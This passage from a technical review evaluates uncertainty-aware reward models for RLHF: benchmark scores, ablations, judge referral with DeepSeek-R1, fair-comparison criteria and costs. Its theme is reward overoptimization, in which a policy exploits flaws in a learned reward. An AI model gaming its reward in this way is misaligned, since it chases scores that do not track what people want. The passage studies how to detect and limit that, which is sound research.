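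The damage measure also makes the ranking of the three runs doubtful. It has the scaling problem described earlier, and it counts only positive gaps between the learned and true rewards. The gap was mostly negative, which by the paper's definition means that the true reward had risen more than the learned one. The swing to −3 million in the least conservative run therefore added nothing to that run's damage score. Three runs would also fall into the reported order by chance one time in six, so the ranking cannot reach the claimed significance level of below 0.05.

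The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the offline stage either, because the weight on the online KL penalty was also proportional to β. The runs varied only β, which restrains every departure from the reference model equally. None penalised uncertainty, so the results can't show whether a policy that is cautious only where data are scarce would be easier or harder to exploit later.

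## Benchmark comparisons with standard pipelines

Whether uncertainty estimates improve on the standard pipeline depends partly on the metric. Researchers use accuracy on fixed comparisons, scores from a gold model, win rates judged by a language model, and human evaluation. A method can beat its baseline on one of these and do no better than it on another.

### What each test measures

*RewardBench* (2024) contains 2,985 prompts about chat, safety and reasoning, each with a better and a worse response, so random guessing would score about 50%. Many reward models now score above 90%. At that level, sampling error alone is about half a percentage point.

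A reward model can score well on a benchmark and still be misled by style. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scores 93.1% on RewardBench. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that the same model scores 49.3%, no better than guessing, on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the worse response is longer and better formatted.

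Training data can also overlap with the benchmark. The first version of Skywork's preference dataset shared some material with RewardBench, and Lou and colleagues used that dataset to train one component of URM. Their results barely changed without that component. But URM was initialized from an earlier Skywork reward model that had probably been trained on the same data, so this check doesn't rule out that the overlap affected the results.

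*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased questions from real users. In most of the test, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. A model that ranked the correct response above each wrong one 90% of the time, independently, would succeed on only 73% of these prompts. One of the six domains, Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. Models do well on Ties when the gap between their scores for right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among their scores for right answers.

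Neither benchmark measures how well a reward model identifies its unreliable scores. Both also use responses that were not optimized against the reward model being tested, so they can't show overoptimization.

A gold reward model's score at a given KL divergence from the reference policy can reveal overoptimization. Researchers have to compare methods at equal divergence, or compare each method's best score, because a method that only slows the policy's movement away from the reference looks safer after the same number of training steps. The gold model can also share the reward models' errors, as in the T5 experiments.

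Win rates judged by a language model depend on the opponent, the judge's preferences and how ties are treated. AlpacaEval 2 also reports a win rate corrected for length, and Lou and colleagues had each pair judged in both orders to cancel any preference for the first answer. The opponent matters most when evaluating uncertainty methods, because a win over the starting model may show only that reinforcement learning worked.

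Human evaluation is the most direct test, but it is usually small in scale. Duan and colleagues asked two experts to compare 50 answers from the policy trained with their Bayesian reward model against those from its starting model. One expert preferred the trained policy in 52% of cases and the starting model in 42%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The other preferred the trained policy in 50% and the starting model in 20%, with many more ties.

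### Does benchmark accuracy predict the policy?

RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-n performance fairly well. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from an 8-billion-parameter policy, on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of its choices.

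RewardBench 2 scores were much more weakly linked to performance after PPO. The researchers trained policies against 17 reward models, starting from a model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced similarly good ones. These policies performed about as well as a DPO model trained on the same preferences, which averaged 60.3. An uncertainty method that adds two points of accuracy within this range of scores might therefore not change the policy's performance.

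Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly in PPO because they came from a different starting model than the policy or were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a top reward model rather than use the model itself. This can conflict with the finding in *RewardUQ* that uncertainty methods do best when they start from an existing reward model. If the best available reward model comes from a different model family than the policy, starting from it may improve benchmark results but make policy training worse.

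*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse policies. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 brought no consistent gain on seven newer benchmarks. One reason may be that accuracy depends only on which of two responses scores higher. Malik and colleagues cite evidence that the variance of a reward model's scores across a policy's responses also affects training, and an uncertainty penalty changes that variance.

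### Ordinary reward models, uncertainty-aware models and judges

The eight Skywork-Reward-V2 models, some of which served as starting models in *RewardUQ*, are ordinary reward models. Liu and colleagues trained them with the plain Bradley–Terry loss on 26 million comparisons, selected from a pool of 40 million. People checked a small part of the data using search engines and other tools. Language models labelled much more, guided by similar examples people had already labelled.

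The pipeline selected this data partly by using the reward model's confidence. If the model predicted a human-labelled pair wrongly, the pipeline retrieved up to eight similar pairs for labelling. If the model predicted correctly and gave its prediction probability p, the pipeline retrieved 8(1 − p) pairs, rounded up, which is four pairs at 60% and one at 90%. The final rewards did not use this probability.

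The table shows scores from the RewardBench 2 paper. QRM is Dorka's quantile method.

| Model | Type | RewardBench 2 | Ties domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit, Qwen 2.5 72B | Language model judge | 82.1 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language model judge | 79.5 | 81.1 |
| QRM, Gemma 2 27B | Predicts a distribution | 76.7 | 83.2 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | Ordinary | 76.5 | 86.2 |
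| Claude Opus 4 | Language model judge | 76.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Reward, Gemma 2 27B | Ordinary | 75.8 | 82.6 |
| URM, Llama 3.1 8B | Predicts a distribution | 73.9 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 73.1 | 74.1 |

Papers from 2026 still use Skywork-Reward-V2 as a leading ordinary model. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) lists the same 84.1 on RewardBench 2. *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026) lists 92.8% on RM-Bench, and 96.0% for a version trained on 40 million pairs. These scores are reprinted in papers and may differ from the live leaderboard. The judges in the table date from 2025, so the table doesn't show how reward models compare with the strongest language models of late 2026.

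Better data improved these scores far more than predicting a distribution did. URM scores 0.8 points higher than the Skywork model of the same size, and QRM scores 0.9 points higher than the Gemma-based one. Both gains are about the size of the sampling error. Skywork-Reward-V2 uses the same ordinary loss and Llama 3.1 8B starting point as its predecessor, but it was trained on new data and scores 11 points higher. Liu and colleagues also found that every Gemma-based variant with a modified loss averaged lower across benchmarks than the ordinary Skywork model. They caution that this may not hold for other model families.

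Model size mattered less than data in two further comparisons. *Patterning in Practice* trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on Skywork's older data and reached 66.9% on RM-Bench, against 67.6% for Skywork's own 27-billion-parameter model. The 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM scores well below the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that INF-ORM was trained on only 80,000 pairs derived from the same older Skywork data. Shared data also makes the RewardBench leaderboard less informative, since 16 of the top 20 models that Liu and colleagues examined had the same base model or very similar training data.

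Lou and colleagues ran an ablation that separates some of these effects within one method. They used the HelpSteer 2 ratings to train versions of URM from two existing reward models.

| Version | Starting from Skywork | Starting from Fsfairx |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| Ordinary output, no distribution | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| Distribution, random-draw loss | 92.9 | 89.9 |
| Distribution, likelihood loss | 91.7 | 87.6 |

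With the weaker starting model, training an ordinary output on new ratings gives 3.9 of the 5.5 points gained on RewardBench. Predicting a distribution adds the other 1.6 points, but only with the loss that shrinks the predicted spread to almost nothing. Some of those 1.6 points may come from weight averaging, because that version merges two training runs. The likelihood version, which gives a usable uncertainty estimate, was slightly less accurate than the ordinary output with both starting models.

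### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

Xu and colleagues refer their reward model's most uncertain comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 for a better judgment, instead of lowering the uncertain rewards. The policy generates new responses throughout training. People label no new data, but DeepSeek-R1's judgments add outside knowledge.

The uncertainty estimate comes from one network and resembles the Laplace approximation. The final layer turns the network's internal representation of a pair into 4,096 random cosine features z. After training, one more pass over the data builds the Hessian H, and the uncertainty is

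u = √(1 + 10 · zᵀH⁻¹z)

The model divides its predicted reward difference by u, which is close to 1 for familiar pairs. This pulls uncertain predictions towards 50%. The predicted difference is also bounded because the cosine features are, whereas a linear head's reward can grow without limit.

If the uncertainty u is above a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 compares the two responses, and its verdict becomes a reward difference of 2, 0 or −2. These correspond to preference probabilities of 88%, 50% and 12%. A response's advantage is its average reward difference from the other responses to the same prompt. For example, if the reward model scores a response 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 points above three others, its advantage is 1.0. If the last comparison is uncertain and DeepSeek-R1 prefers the other response, the 1.5 becomes −2 and the advantage falls to −0.17.

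The researchers compared this rule with sending the same number of pairs chosen at random.

| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy: uncertain pairs | Accuracy: random pairs | Time: uncertain pairs | Time: random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s | 107 s |
| RewardBench | 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 156 s | 149 s |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s | 208 s |
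| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 540 s | 361 s |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s | 541 s |
| RewardBench | All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s | 1,113 s |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s | 518 s |
| RM-Bench | 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% | 632 s | 625 s |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s | 1,093 s |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 2,200 s | 1,979 s |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s | 2,615 s |
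| RM-Bench | All | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s | 5,642 s |

The judge takes longer on uncertain pairs, so comparing by number of calls overstates their advantage over random pairs. On RewardBench, accuracy after 540 seconds was 90.6% with uncertain pairs and 89.1% with random ones. This 1.5-point lead compares with 2.5 points for equal numbers of calls at the highest partial rate. The times also depend on the judge's limit of 200 requests a minute.

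The gains in policy training were smaller. The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on about 19,000 prompts with four responses each. Arena-Hard measures win rates against an older GPT-4 model, and AlpacaEval 2 measures length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Pairs sent to the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, untrained | 24.5% | 22.31% | 7.47 |
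| None | 28.1% | 25.40% | 7.65 |
| Uncertain, 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.28% | 7.65 |
| Random, 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.70% | 7.71 |
| Uncertain, 9.0% | 28.9% | 26.34% | 7.63 |
| Random, 9.3% | 27.7% | 25.14% | 7.41 |
| Uncertain, 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.45% | 7.71 |
| Random, 17.5% | 28.5% | 25.98% | 7.45 |

Choosing uncertain pairs beat choosing random ones in eight of the nine comparisons. But the Arena-Hard scores have margins of error of about two points, and ordinary training without the judge accounted for 3.6 of the 5.3 points gained. No policy was trained on the judge's verdicts for every pair, so it is also unclear how much improvement was possible.

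The approach needs a judge that is clearly better than the reward model. The reward model here was trained on a small dataset, but Skywork-Reward-V2, which is the same size, scores 92.8% on RM-Bench, higher than the 88.1% of the judge, DeepSeek-R1. Sending Skywork-Reward-V2's uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1 could make the rewards worse unless the two models make different mistakes.

### Which method comparisons are fair

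In a fair test, both methods use the same preference data and starting model, the baseline uses its own best KL coefficient, and the evaluator is not the one that supplied the training labels. The table applies these criteria to results from across the field. "Unconfirmed" means the baseline may not have had its best coefficient. Where two figures appear, the method's comes before the baseline's.

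| Method | Baseline | Model size | Data | Evaluator | Result | Baseline's KL coefficient tuned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with variance penalty (Coste and colleagues) | PPO, one reward model | 1.4B policy | Gold-model labels, 25% flipped | The same gold model | Won 63.1% | Several values tried |
| Ensemble average, different pretraining (Eisenstein and colleagues) | PPO, one reward model | 3B reward models | Human dialogue comparisons | Larger T5 reward model | Reward 2.65 vs 2.25 | Several values tried |
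| Variance-weighted KL penalty (Banerjee and Gopalan) | PPO | GPT-2 policy | Film reviews | 8B reward model | Reward 0.22 vs 0.34 | Matched for distance moved |
| AdvPO | PPO | 7B | Human dialogue comparisons | GPT-4 and people | Won 31.0%, lost 20.0% | Unconfirmed |
| PET, no KL penalty | PPO with KL penalty | 1B policy | Reddit summaries | 32B language model | Win rate 40.8% vs 40.2% | Unconfirmed |
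| SignCert-PO | GRPO variant | 3B policy | AlpacaFarm | Gold evaluator | Win rate 50.8% vs 42.3% | Settings chosen by gold win rate |
| UA-PbRL | Standard RLHF | 8B | PKU-SafeRLHF-10K | GPT-4o | Win rate 65.7% vs 59.3% | Unconfirmed |
| Uncertainty-penalized DPO, multiplied version | DPO | 355M policy | Dialogue | The ensemble used in training | Reward 0.099 vs −0.001 | Unconfirmed |
| URM with uncertainty penalty | PPO with URM, no penalty | 8B reward model | HelpSteer 2 | GPT-4 | Win rate above 60.2% vs 60.2% | No, default settings |
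| Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model | Starting model only | 8B | Skywork preferences | GPT-4.1 | Won 50%, lost 22% | No trained baseline |
| Judge for 18.3% of pairs | Same training without the judge | 8B | HelpSteer2-Preference | GPT-4.1 | Win rate 29.8% vs 28.1% | No, fixed at 0.01 |

The comparison by Eisenstein and colleagues comes closest to meeting all the conditions, because its result held when PaLM 2 served as a separate judge. But it supports averaging reward models and doesn't test a penalty for disagreement among them. Coste and colleagues tested such a penalty with several coefficients, but evaluated it with the same gold model that had supplied the labels.

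Cautious methods looked less impressive when researchers controlled how far the policy moved, as Banerjee and Gopalan did, or kept a working KL penalty in the baseline, as in the PET experiment. SignCert-PO has a larger lead, but the settings were chosen using the gold win rate. Random referral is a good control for the uncertainty estimate because it uses the same reward model and judge as uncertainty-based referral, with nearly the same number of judge calls.

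Duan and colleagues also tested their policies, and policies trained with other reward models, on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following. They report that their method raised the average score from 62.83% to 74.98% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 55.68% to 62.25% for a second Llama model. However, the reported averages for the starting models don't match their individual benchmark scores, although those for the new method do. Recalculating the starting averages from those scores gives 67.5% and 62.1%, which reduces the gain from 12.2 to 7.5 points for the first model and from 6.6 to 0.2 points for the second.

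Nearly all of the remaining gain for Llama 3.1 comes from two benchmarks, Race and TriviaQA. The policies in the column labelled SK, apparently trained with the ordinary Skywork reward model, average 67.5% and 62.8% after the same correction. The new method therefore scores clearly higher than ordinary training with one policy and slightly lower with the other.

### Training and scoring costs

The compute used for scoring matters most in reinforcement learning, because the reward model scores every new response. Full ensembles multiply this compute. A Bayesian last layer adds only a matrix calculation, which Hahami and colleagues note grows with the square of the number of features. With 4,096 features, that is about 17 million multiplications per response, whereas an 8-billion-parameter network needs roughly 8 billion for every token.

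Xu and colleagues' method avoids an ensemble, but its reward model reads responses in pairs and scores every pair in both orders. Four responses therefore need 12 passes instead of four, and a GRPO group of 64 would need 4,032 instead of 64. The method also uses DeepSeek-R1 as a judge, which made 21,363 comparisons in the run with 18.3% referral, or up to about 280 for each batch of 256 prompts.

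Skywork-Reward-V2 instead requires more resources for data and training. Humans and language models curated its 26 million preference pairs, 325 times as many as the 80,000 in Skywork's older dataset. Scoring takes the same compute as with an ordinary reward model of that size, and developers who download the published model don't have to train it themselves.

### Use in production

Companies have taken part in this research. Most of the referral study's authors worked at Amazon, and three of the researchers who developed URM worked at the Chinese AI company Baichuan. Both papers describe experiments, and neither reports use in a product.

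Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), comes closest to a commitment to use uncertainty-aware rewards. It proposes judge models that are cheap to run and flag uncertain cases for further guidance, but warns that language models do not reliably report their own uncertainty. The plan does not document production use, and it remains unclear whether any major laboratory trains its released models with uncertainty-aware rewards.
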